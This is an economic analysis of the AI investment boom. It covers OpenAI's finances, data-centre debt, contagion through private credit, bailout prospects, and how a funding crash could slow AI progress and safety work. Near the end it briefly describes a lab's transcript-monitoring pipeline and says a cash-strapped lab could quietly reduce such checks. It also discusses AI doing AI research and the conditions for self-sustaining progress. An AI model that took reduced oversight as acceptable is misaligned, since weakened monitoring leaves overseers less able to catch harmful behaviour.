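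Storm also underestimated demand from ordinary customers. He wrote that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for it, but gave this as about 4 million people instead of 40 million. At $20 a month, 40 million subscribers would bring in $9.6 billion a year, most of the $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. Storm had put revenue from paying ChatGPT users at about $3 billion and concluded that OpenAI depended largely on other AI companies.

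The core of the cost argument still holds, though. OpenAI's revenue has roughly quadrupled since Storm wrote, but in the third quarter of 2026 its adjusted costs were still more than twice its revenue. Storm cites a calculation that OpenAI would need $983 billion of revenue in 2030 to support the infrastructure it had planned, which would mean more than doubling today's $50 billion every year for four years. OpenAI can reduce the revenue it needs by scaling back its plans, so the calculation is a better argument against building everything it announced than against the company itself.

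DW's *AI bubble about to pop as returns on investment fall short?* (2025) reports an even larger estimate of waste. Julien Garran of the research firm MacroStrategy Partnership said that misallocated capital equalled 65% of American GDP, or about $20 trillion. That figure doesn't measure AI spending. The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's count had spent less than $1 trillion on all their capital investment since 2022, so waste in their data centres could not account for the estimate.

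The same article quoted the Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey on falling use of AI by American companies in the summer of 2025. Dominguez cites a later index by the payments company Ramp that points the other way, putting adoption at 55.9% of businesses in September 2026, although spending per company had levelled off. Ramp's index and the official survey that Frey used cover different businesses, so their percentages aren't comparable.

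### When apparent waste pays off

A project can lose money for its owner and still be a good use of capital. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion over its life, and its customers get $14 billion of value but pay only $8 billion because competition has pushed prices down. The owner loses $2 billion, but society gains $4 billion overall. EPI makes this point about AI as a whole, which could greatly raise productivity yet earn little profit. Gartner's gap measures the owners' losses, so it can overstate how much capital is wasted.

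Low returns today can also precede high ones. USC Marshall's *Why “Inefficient” AI Spending May Power Future Growth* describes a study by Mete Kılıç and Şelale Tüzel of nearly 50 years of records from American listed companies. About one in five firms invested heavily despite below-median productivity, which the Hsieh–Klenow approach would treat as misallocation. These firms were younger and filed more than twice as many patents as others. In a typical year, about 4% of them made a leap in which sales doubled and productivity rose by about half, compared with 1.6% of ordinary firms. In a simulated economy where firms ignored the chance of a leap, capital looked better allocated but productivity was lower.

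The finding is a good reason not to judge an AI startup by this year's return, but it is a weaker defence of the whole boom. At 4% a year, only about 18% of these firms would make a leap within five years. The companies that spend most on AI are also among the most profitable in the world, which makes them very different from the young, unproductive firms in the study. The study also compares firms within the range of past investment, so it can't show whether the last trillion dollars of AI spending earns as much as the first.

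Research on booms is also mixed. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2013) found that startups that got their first funding when venture money was plentiful were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more and produced more patents, with more citations, than startups funded in quieter years. Abundant money seems to let investors try riskier ideas. Valentin Haddad, Paul Ho and Erik Loualiche (2022) studied American patents from 1926 to 2010 and found that investors valued new patents more highly during bubbles, although the patents were no better by measures that ignore share prices.

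### What railways, fibre and chips leave behind

Defenders of the boom often say that even failed railroads and telecom companies left useful networks. In the depression that began in 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of American railroad track went into receivership, but trains kept running on it. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) estimated that removing the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%. Farmers gained a great deal that never reached the railroads' shareholders.

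Fibre-optic cable followed a similar path. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. The Singapore company ST Telemedia later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The cable barely aged, and later owners could fit better lasers and receivers at each end to carry far more data. Internet companies then got cheap capacity that earlier investors had paid to build.

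Unlike fiber-optic cable, AI chips lose much of their value if they sit idle for a few years. Suppose a cable loses 3% of its value a year and a chip loses 35%. After three idle years, the cable is worth 91% of what it cost and the chip 27%. Owners disagree about how fast chips age, but nobody thinks they last as long as cable. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, so a failed owner would leave behind mainly the building and the power supply. If the same split applied to the $7.5 trillion that Gartner expects companies to spend, about $2.5 trillion would go into lasting assets.

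Some benefits of the boom are harder to measure. Trained engineers move to new employers, research methods spread, and new grid connections can serve a factory if a data centre closes. Models quickly become outdated, but many of the techniques behind them carry over to the next generation.

Fibre also became cheap because its first owners went bankrupt and had to sell. If a creditor had kept Global Crossing going for three more years, the benefit would have come later, but most of it would have survived. With chips, the same delay would destroy most of their usefulness to a new owner.

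### China's idle data centres

Part of China's AI building boom has already gone wrong. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025. It cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. In July 2025, Reuters reported that some centres were running at 20–30% of capacity and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus.

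Many builders had chosen western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. Those locations suit training models, which can happen anywhere, but by 2025 more of the demand came from answering users' requests, and companies prefer to do that in centres near their customers. Some builders had no experience with AI, and local officials were keen to show growth. Cheap loans, land and power also attracted people who cared little about the computing itself.

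While this capacity sat idle, Chinese AI companies could not get enough advanced chips because of American export controls. This is misallocation in the sense of the two-firm example. The last chip in a remote centre earned almost nothing while a chip in a better place would have earned a lot, and a national total of computing power would not have shown the difference.

American builders are better protected against this mistake because hyperscalers risk their own money and mostly build for their own use or for customers who have already signed contracts. The protection is weaker where lenders don't care about the site because they have a supplier's guarantee or a wealthy tenant's promise. It also doesn't help when customers start to want a different kind of computing, which can leave a well-run data centre in the wrong place.

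### Credit booms and productivity

The AI boom's turn to borrowing may matter as much as the amount of building. Claudio Borio and three colleagues at the BIS (2015) studied more than 20 rich countries over about 40 years and found that a typical credit boom lowered productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year while it lasted. Much of the loss came from workers moving into industries where productivity grows slowly, especially construction. The damage was much greater when a financial crisis followed, partly because workers then had to leave the bloated industries while few others were hiring.

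Spending on data centres draws in fewer American workers than the same sum spent on houses would, because chips account for most of the cost and American companies import many of them. A finished data centre also employs few people. Unlike houses, AI might speed up other industries.

But building data centres takes electricians, engineers and construction crews, whom housebuilders and factories also need. Borio and his colleagues' quarter-point figure is an average across booms in many industries over four decades, none of which involved a technology like AI, so it would be a mistake to apply it directly. The closest parallel is in construction, where almost half of spending on private offices already depends on companies continuing to order data centres, and more and more of those companies are borrowing to do so.

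## How losses on AI investments could spread through the financial system

If a company pays for a data centre out of its profits, any loss falls mainly on its own shareholders. Losses on borrowed money can also reach bond funds, insurers and banks, which may then lend less to unrelated borrowers. Economists call this contagion, and delays in closing failing firms can make it worse.

### Why late losses are larger

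A lender that keeps a weak project open by adding unpaid interest to its debt can lose more later, because the debt grows while the assets behind it lose value. Suppose a data centre owes $5 billion, and its chips and buildings would sell for $4 billion today. If the lender closes the data centre now, it loses $1 billion. If it instead adds 7% interest to the debt every year while the assets lose 20% of their value a year, the data centre will owe $6.1 billion after three years and sell for $2 billion. The lender will then have to report a loss of $4.1 billion, including $1.1 billion of unpaid interest that it had already counted as income.

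More investors also come to depend on the same customers. Schmedders argues that investments in shares, bonds and private credit that look separate often rely on a few technology giants. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so CoreWeave's lenders were largely relying on Microsoft. Those lenders included CDPQ, which manages pension money in Canada. In August 2026 a Fidelity mutual fund had more than 1.6% of its portfolio in CoreWeave bonds.

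Suppose a fund makes ten loans, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least half of the loans fail is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten borrowers depend on one customer and fail when that customer cuts its spending, the chance is 1 in 20. The fund's average loss is the same in both cases, but it faces a serious risk of ruin only in the second.

When weak projects stay open, investors also don't find out what the projects' assets would sell for. Suppose 20 funds have made loans secured by used chips, and all assume the chips would sell for 60% of their original cost, though no one has yet had to sell any. Then one borrower goes bankrupt and its chips sell for 30%. All 20 funds have to lower their valuations at once, although only one had a borrower that failed. If weak projects had closed one by one, the funds would have seen prices fall gradually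 and could have lent less.

An attempted sale in early November could have provided such a price. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) described an unnamed seller offering about a dozen data-centre loans. One was connected to a site in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Oracle had issued a force majeure notice there, which is a claim that events outside a company's control have disrupted a contract.

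### A spending cut, step by step

Suppose a hyperscaler announces that it will spend $150 billion next year instead of $200 billion. It breaks no contract and pays all its bills.

Shares in the AI boom's suppliers fall first, and they can fall before the suppliers' profits do. A common way to value a steadily growing company is to divide next year's profit by the difference between the return investors want and the growth they expect. If investors want a 10% return and expect 6% growth, a maker of cooling equipment that will earn $1 billion next year is worth $25 billion. If they expect only 4% growth, it is worth $16.7 billion, a third less.

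Suppliers' shares fell sharply in 2026, though the hyperscalers were still increasing their spending. ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026) reported that chipmakers' shares plunged worldwide on 23 June. By mid-November, manufacturing, utility and mining companies with links to data centres had lost $4.2 trillion of market value since June, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026). Investors feared slower building, local limits on data centres, higher interest rates and the strain on technology companies' cash. Caterpillar, a leading supplier of gas generators to data centres, fell 44%, and Oklo, which is developing nuclear reactors to power them, fell 49%, according to the Financial Times' count, relayed in Kommersant's *FT* (2026).

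Data-centre bonds fall next, because investors want a higher return for lending to the same few customers. 杨, in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, relayed a Bloomberg report that bonds for Oracle's Michigan campus had dropped from an initial price of 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88. An investor who spent $1 billion on them at the initial price would have lost about $108 million on paper, even if every payment arrived on time.

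Pimco had avoided much of this by selling about half of its Hyperion and Oracle bonds while prices were high. The sales protected Pimco's clients but did not reduce the risk to the financial system, because other investors now own those bonds. Pimco also stayed out of several later deals, including Oracle's New Mexico loan and about $11 billion of junk bonds from SoftBank. It continued to invest in AI, however, taking $4 billion of a large SpaceX financing.

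A rating agency's view of one customer can also affect several bonds at once. On 30 October, S&P changed its outlook from stable to negative for Meta and for the vehicles that had borrowed for its campuses in Louisiana and Texas. Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*, reported that S&P expects Meta's spending to exceed its operating cash flow by $132 billion from 2026 to 2028. Meta's debt could pass one year's earnings as early as 2027, up from about a tenth in 2025, largely because it leases so many data centres. S&P counts leases as debt, so it still took Hyperion into account even though the project was kept off the balance sheet. Meta replied that its AI spending was already producing better returns for advertisers.

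Lenders then become reluctant to replace old loans, which can get even a sound project into trouble. Suppose a data centre has to repay $6 billion this year and will earn $600 million a year from a reliable tenant for the next 20 years. At 7% interest, those earnings would support a new 20-year loan of about $6.4 billion, enough to repay the old one. At 10%, they would support only $5.1 billion. The owners would have to find $900 million or hand the data centre over to the lenders, even though it is still worth running.

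If many owners fail to find the money, they cancel other projects, suppliers lose orders, and their shares fall again. The damage can start before anyone defaults.

In the autumn of 2026, lenders were still distinguishing between borrowers. They charged CoreWeave's parent company very high rates but lent cheaply against its contracts with Meta. A spending cut can also help holders of existing bonds. 观点新媒体's *Pimco：数据中心建设放缓 AI债券利差或收窄* (2026) reported Pimco's view that the extra interest on AI infrastructure bonds may shrink as building slows, because investors will have fewer new bonds to absorb. That would benefit owners of finished data centres with good tenants, but not a neocloud that needs new loans to keep growing.

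### The market since October

The S&P 500 also dropped more than 11% below its early-October record, and Nvidia lost nearly half its value from its peak on 6 October, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). On 29 October Alphabet had its worst day on record after reporting negative free cash flow for the second quarter in a row. OpenAI reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

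Share prices then recovered part of the loss. The S&P 500 gained 5.6% in the week of Thanksgiving, its best week since April 2025 (AP, *Stocks jump to close out erratic week*, 2026), but it and the Nasdaq index were still heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). By 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record and Nvidia was about 34% below its own. On 4 December another sharp fall in AI shares wiped out that week's gains (Choe, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*, 2026).

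According to AP, the main cause of the autumn fall was doubt about whether AI will earn enough to justify the spending. Other causes were higher oil prices due to war in the Middle East, expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates again, and a congressional investigation into whether Nvidia's chips had reached China in breach of export controls. One reason for the rebound was Jensen Huang's surprise return as Nvidia's chief executive, which has little to do with whether data centres will pay off. The episode is therefore a weak test of how lenders would react to a hyperscaler cutting its plans.

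### Who would bear the losses

The ECB judged in November 2026 that euro-area banks don't have enough invested in AI for a fall in its value to hurt them much directly. They also have plenty of capital, ready cash and healthy profits. The ECB was more worried about investment funds and other nonbanks, where it considers safeguards "less developed", according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). It expects any losses to spread from shares to bonds, because companies now use debt to fund more of their AI infrastructure. European investors hold some of that debt directly, through bonds that American technology companies have issued in euros, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). In May the ECB had also warned about European links to the American private credit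 funds that finance AI, the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reported.

Banks could still pass on a shock because they lend to these funds. Suppose a private credit fund owns $100 million of loans and has borrowed $40 million from a bank that lends up to 40% of the loans' value. The loans would have to lose 60% of their value before the bank lost anything. But if the fund marks them down by only 10%, its borrowing limit falls to $36 million, and it has to repay $4 million quickly. It may sell assets or turn away new borrowers to raise the money, which would make credit scarcer even though the bank had lost nothing.

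The table compares the main investors in AI debt and shares.

| Investor | How AI losses could reach it | What limits or worsens them |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Loans it cannot sell on; credit to private funds | Its capital is large, and the funds' own investors lose first |
| Private credit fund | Loans to neoclouds and developers | Its investors usually can't withdraw quickly, but its banks can demand repayment |
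| Bond mutual fund | Market prices of AI bonds | Investors can withdraw daily, which may force it to sell |
| Insurer | Long-term bonds and private loans | It rarely has to sell quickly, but a downgrade can raise the capital it must hold |
| Pension fund | Shares, bonds and stakes in private funds | It pays out over decades, so it can usually wait |

The IMF estimated in October 2025 that American and euro-area banks had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to nonbanks, an average of 9% of their lending. Losses could spread through these links, but most of the exposure is unrelated to AI, so the total doesn't measure how large AI losses would be. The IMF's warning about wrong-way risk in suppliers' guarantees, where a supplier may be least able to honor a guarantee when it is needed, is more specific to AI. The BIS found that AI loans are a small part of the average private credit fund's lending,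 but a few funds could have much larger shares.

The Bank of England reached similar conclusions in December 2025. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt. It also began an exercise to learn how banks and private funds would react to one another in a downturn, which figures on each group's loans cannot show. In the United States, about 30% of the market participants the Federal Reserve surveyed in autumn 2025 named a change in sentiment about AI among their biggest worries.

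### Would governments rescue AI companies?

Lenders who expect a government rescue have a reason to keep lending, even if no government has promised one. The lender described earlier can recover 40 by closing a borrower but expects only 34 from waiting (a 30% chance of 90 and a 70% chance of 10). If it thinks the government might step in after a failure and make sure it gets the full 90, waiting beats closing once it puts the chance of that rescue above about 11%. A government that denies any plan for a bailout therefore removes the incentive to wait only if lenders almost completely believe it.

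American officials and companies have publicly ruled out a federal bailout. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She withdrew the idea after an outcry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Days before Friar's remark, however, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and AI servers. Though a subsidy rather than a bailout, the credit would also make weak projects look better.

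Sacks argued that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that others would replace any that failed. This is a good reason to let a single lab close, because its staff, models and contracts could move to a rival, whereas a failing bank can trap its customers' money and stop payments. The argument is less convincing if several labs lose their funding together, because the rivals that might buy them would be short of money too. Hyperscalers might still buy them, but regulators might object to three or four companies controlling so much of the industry.

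The case for a rescue rests mainly on national security and on the number of investors who would lose money. American officials describe AI as a race with China, and in August 2025 the government agreed to put public money into the struggling chipmaker Intel, which it considers strategically important, in return for a stake of about 10%. But rescuing an AI lab would cost more. If OpenAI's adjusted losses continued at their third-quarter rate for a year, they would exceed half of the roughly $80 billion the government spent rescuing the American car industry after 2008.

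When the US government rescued General Motors through bankruptcy in 2009, the old shareholders lost almost everything, but the company kept making cars. A government that wanted to keep an AI lab's computers running might similarly let the lab's shareholders lose their money but keep paying its data-centre rent, which helps repay the data centres' lenders. Lenders who expect this have more reason than shareholders to keep funding weak projects.

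The AI industry could also receive support without any decision to rescue it. Since 2010, American law has barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to save a single failing company, but the Fed can still support whole markets. In March 2020 it announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and companies' borrowing costs fell before it had bought any. A similar programme during an AI slump would raise the price of data-centre bonds along with other companies' bonds.

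### Why the damage might stay with shareholders

The fall in AI shares has so far hurt shareholders but hasn't caused a wave of defaults. Shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't demand their money back from the company, so they can't start a run as depositors can. The $4.2 trillion loss followed a $9.4 trillion gain over the previous 12 months, so the suppliers were still worth $5.2 trillion more than before the gain, but people who bought in June did far worse than shareholders as a whole.

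The dotcom crash suggests that losses on AI investments need not cause a severe recession. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, yet the recession was mild. The fall in house prices after 2006 did much more damage because it hit banks that had borrowed heavily. Today's hyperscalers look stronger than the borrowers in either episode. Meta's debt would still be well within investment grade even if S&P downgraded it by one notch, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026).

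Funding also remained available for strong companies when the market was near its lowest point. On 16 November a Blackstone property trust announced a deal to buy a 75% stake in 13 new Amazon data centres for about $5 billion, and Amazon will rent them for up to 32 years (Rojas, 2026, *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion*). Three days later Anthropic completed its record stock market listing, in a week when the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its peak.

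Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, argues that in a typical bubble companies build first and wait for customers, whereas AI companies worry about keeping up with demand. Blackstone owns data centres and lends to them, so it has an interest in this view, but the cloud companies' backlogs and CoreWeave's reports of high rents for older chips support his argument for now. The market strategist Ed Yardeni argues that shortages of capital and power, along with political opposition, could prolong the boom by slowing it.

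A large enough fall in share prices could cause a recession even without a credit crisis, because people who feel poorer spend less. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dotcom bust would erase more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth. The ECB found that optimism about AI was partly offsetting the damage from higher energy prices. If investors lost faith in AI, the economy would lose that support while oil was still expensive and interest rates were rising.

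## What delayed or sudden closures would do to AI development

When a weak AI project closes, it leaves behind chips, power contracts and researchers, and the pace of AI development depends partly on who gets them. Weak projects could survive for years because their funders benefit from keeping them going, or they could close gradually. Funding could also stop suddenly, which would close sound projects along with weak ones.

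### Who gets the chips, power and staff

A weak AI lab that survives keeps its researchers and rented chips as long as someone funds it. A weak neocloud ties up fewer resources because it rents its chips to others. CoreWeave could fail to cover its interest for years and lose its investors money while Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made good use of its computing power.

A neocloud that survived after its customers left could be holding powered buildings that other companies need. In Bisnow's *Booming AI Startups Concern Some Data Center Executives*, the lawyer Jeffrey Moerdler pointed out that neoclouds lease buildings for 15 years while their customers sign for three at most. CoreWeave's contracts are longer, averaging about five years. Many of the largest customers are hyperscalers that rent only until they finish their own data centres.

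AI data centres that closed one at a time would probably find buyers, judging by the bankruptcies of bitcoin miners, which also fill buildings with specialised chips. Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations* (2025) reported that Rhodium was selling nearly all its assets for $185 million to Whinstone, its landlord and power supplier. When another miner went bankrupt in 2026, a bidder offered $52 million for two Texas sites with their equipment and power rights, according to The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11*.

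Researchers can move without a court's approval, but a lab's models are harder to transfer. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that the law has not settled what a bankrupt AI company owns, because its business depends on licensed data and rented cloud services. A buyer could get the staff and customers without a clear right to the models.

If funding stopped suddenly, many sellers would face few buyers, and unfinished projects would suffer most. Parekh describes several that depend on money they have not yet raised. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, has not completed any data centres and needs $174 billion to deliver $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI. The neocloud Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, compared with nearly 500,000 planned. Nebius, another neocloud, has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion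 its plans require.

| | Weak projects survive | Steady closures | Funding stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weak labs keep theirs; neoclouds go on renting theirs out | Lenders sell or rent them out while they still have value | Many reach the market together, and companies with cash get them cheaply |
| Sites and power | Current holders keep them, even if they can't finish building | Landlords, power suppliers and other developers take over | Hyperscalers take the best sites; work stops on many others |
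| Researchers | They stay while the pay lasts | They join rivals or start companies | The largest companies hire some; others leave AI research |

### How much progress depends on funding

AI models improve when labs train them with more computing power and use that power more efficiently through better algorithms and data. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold.

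The two gains multiply, so together they are equivalent to a roughly 50-fold increase in compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the growth in compute accounts for about 41% of the total (log 5 ÷ log 50). That share would be 70% if the software gain were twofold and 29% if it were fiftyfold.

These shares probably understate the contribution of spending on chips, because some better algorithms pay off only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that the advantage of transformers, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with compute. They reconstructed a 3,360-fold efficiency gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from switching to transformers and from a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data,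 and both changes help large models more than small ones. The result is uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the models it describes. Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower spending would affect AI progress. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR of the longest software tasks an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, with length defined by how long the tasks take skilled people. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon, because labs train models with less computing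 power and run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Task length must double about 4.4 times to go from one working day to one working month, which takes 31 months at the old pace and 61 months at half of it. Using OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues expected month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they expected a delay of seven years. They forecast the effect of a slowdown that OpenAI was already planning, so a funding crisis could cause a longer delay. Their dates rest on 2025 data, so the proportional link between compute and progress is more useful than the dates. They tested part of this link on two families of open models and found a reasonable fit, but they do not consider the evidence decisive.

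### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends on computing power for experiments and that extra research labour can't replace it. AI systems now do part of the research, which may weaken that assumption. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

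Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They multiply three numbers:

(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms)

If the product is above 1, progress is self-sustaining. They estimate the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, meaning each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the gain at about 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6.

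At 0.6, progress would slow if spending on chips and staff stopped growing. But the 9% is a rough estimate based on reports of how much faster engineers work, and the estimate has been rising. If it passed 15%, labs might keep accelerating on the chips they already had, and a funding stop would slow them much less. The effect of a crash on AI progress therefore depends on when it comes.

### Three paths, three speeds

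Weak labs that survive can slow progress at first and speed it up later. Suppose chipmakers supply 10 million AI chips this year and weak labs take 2 million. If those labs closed, stronger ones could use all 10 million. But the weak labs' orders encourage chipmakers to expand. Suppose supply would reach 20 million within five years with those orders and 15 million without them. If weak labs still took a fifth, stronger labs would have 16 million chips, compared with 15 million if the weak labs had closed.

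That benefit takes years to arrive. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years and a new factory four to five. Weak labs also employ experienced researchers, who can't be trained quickly. While chips and powered buildings are scarce, as in 2026, weak labs probably slow the leaders more than they help them. This slowdown is probably small for now, because the labs that use the most computing power also have large revenues.

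Steady closures look best for progress because they would move chips and staff to stronger labs without stopping new construction. They would still reduce total orders somewhat, which would slow the growth of chip supply.

A sudden stop in funding would hit labs unequally. OpenAI would have to cut its adjusted third-quarter costs by more than half to live on revenue from customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, against revenue of about $17 billion. Labs would probably cut research before the compute that serves paying customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so the search for better algorithms would lose a lot of compute.

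Cheaper chips would limit the damage at first. In China's glut, the rent for a server with eight Nvidia chips fell by 58%. At that discount, a lab with half its old budget could rent 20% more chips than before, if it could get out of its existing contracts. Data centres already under construction would also keep opening for a while. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argues that a cut in investment might take a couple of years to affect capabilities, and that new advances could revive investment by then. But once investment returned, new data centres would take years to build, so the recovery would be delayed too.

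A much smaller interruption came in November 2026, when Anthropic postponed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

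Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to test a stricter rule. They found that if labs had to wait 60 days before using each new model for research, AI far beyond human ability would arrive about four months later. Researchers would still have their chips, salaries and older models under this rule. An industry-wide funding cut could take away chips and jobs at several labs for years, and rivals could not make up the lost work. The two-to-three-day figure is therefore very weak evidence about what a crash would do.

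### Whether money narrows the search for ideas

Most of the money in AI goes to one family of systems, large language models built on transformers. The five largest deals of early 2026 made up 55% of everything American AI startups raised in the first half of the year. Researchers had been moving to companies long before that. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing and that companies' research was less varied than universities'.

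These figures are consistent with the worry that money narrows research, but they don't prove it, because researchers also concentrate on methods that work. The largest gain Gundlach and colleagues measured came from replacing one design with another, which is a reason to fund alternatives. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a lab may need a lot of computing power to recognise the next better design.

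Plentiful money also funds unusual ideas. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that startups funded in hot markets were riskier but more inventive. This pattern was strongest among the most experienced investors, which suggests that it isn't just the result of foolish investing. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that investors in hot markets still fund everything they would have funded before, plus more radical projects. In AI, the prominent researcher Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds models of how the physical world behaves instead of larger language models.

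Investors who fear that funding will stop can retreat to safer ideas before any money disappears, a problem Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. The project in the earlier example needs $200 million for a trial and another $800 million if the trial succeeds. An investor who pays in two stages expects to gain $1.64 billion, but only $0.72 billion if there is a 50% chance that nobody will have money for the second stage. Paying the full $1 billion at the start avoids that risk, but the expected gain is then only $1 billion because the investor can no longer stop after a failed trial. Investors who expect a funding shortage would therefore do better to choose a safer startup with an expected gain of $1.2 billion, even though the riskier project is worth more in good times.

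Propping up weak firms can also reduce innovation. In *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation?*, Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues (2024) studied Spanish industries from 2010 to 2016, using data on about 425,000 firms. They measured zombie lending by how many weak firms an industry had and how many of its firms borrowed from poorly capitalised banks. Over the six years, the patent stock grew 19.3 percentage points less in industries with high levels of both than in industries with low levels, or about 3 points a year against average growth of 4.5%. Fewer innovative firms entered the affected industries, and existing firms innovated less.

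The drop was concentrated in industries where firms had similar technology. These firms innovate to get ahead of close rivals, and have less reason to when weak firms' survival dampens competition. Schmidt and colleagues also predicted which banks would be weak from their property lending in 2006, before the crisis, so that a slump in a borrower's industry would not explain the result. But banks with property losses may also have lent less to healthy firms, so scarce credit, rather than zombies, could explain some of the drop in patents.

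The Spanish result is relevant to leading AI labs because they also use similar technology to compete. But the labs are competing intensely, and startups are raising first rounds at a record pace. The harm would be more likely later, if a few funders protected their own labs while new ones could not get chips or money.

A sudden loss of funding could change the direction of AI research. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, private investors stop funding giant training facilities and the frontier shifts to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. The scenario also has models struggling with basic reasoning in 2026, which proved far too pessimistic. Still, labs with less money would have a strong reason to make models cheaper to train and run.

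### Less money for safety, or more time

Careful testing is a heavier financial burden for a lab that is short of cash. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, six more weeks of testing would delay about $700 million in sales. That is less than 1% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its stock market listing, but about a third of the cash of a lab with $2 billion left.

Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers, according to IT之家. A struggling lab could also save money by doing less of this routine checking, and outsiders might not notice.

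The opposing argument is that slower progress gives safety researchers time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower capability gains for this reason, although he meant deliberate pacing rather than a crash. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as Anthropic notes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, so it could continue with fewer chips. But it brings in little revenue, which makes its staff vulnerable to layoffs.

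A slowdown helps only if safety work falls by a smaller percentage than the pace of progress does. If capabilities improved half as fast and safety work fell by 30%, labs would do 40% more safety work for each step in capability (0.7 ÷ 0.5). If safety work fell by 60%, they would do 20% less.

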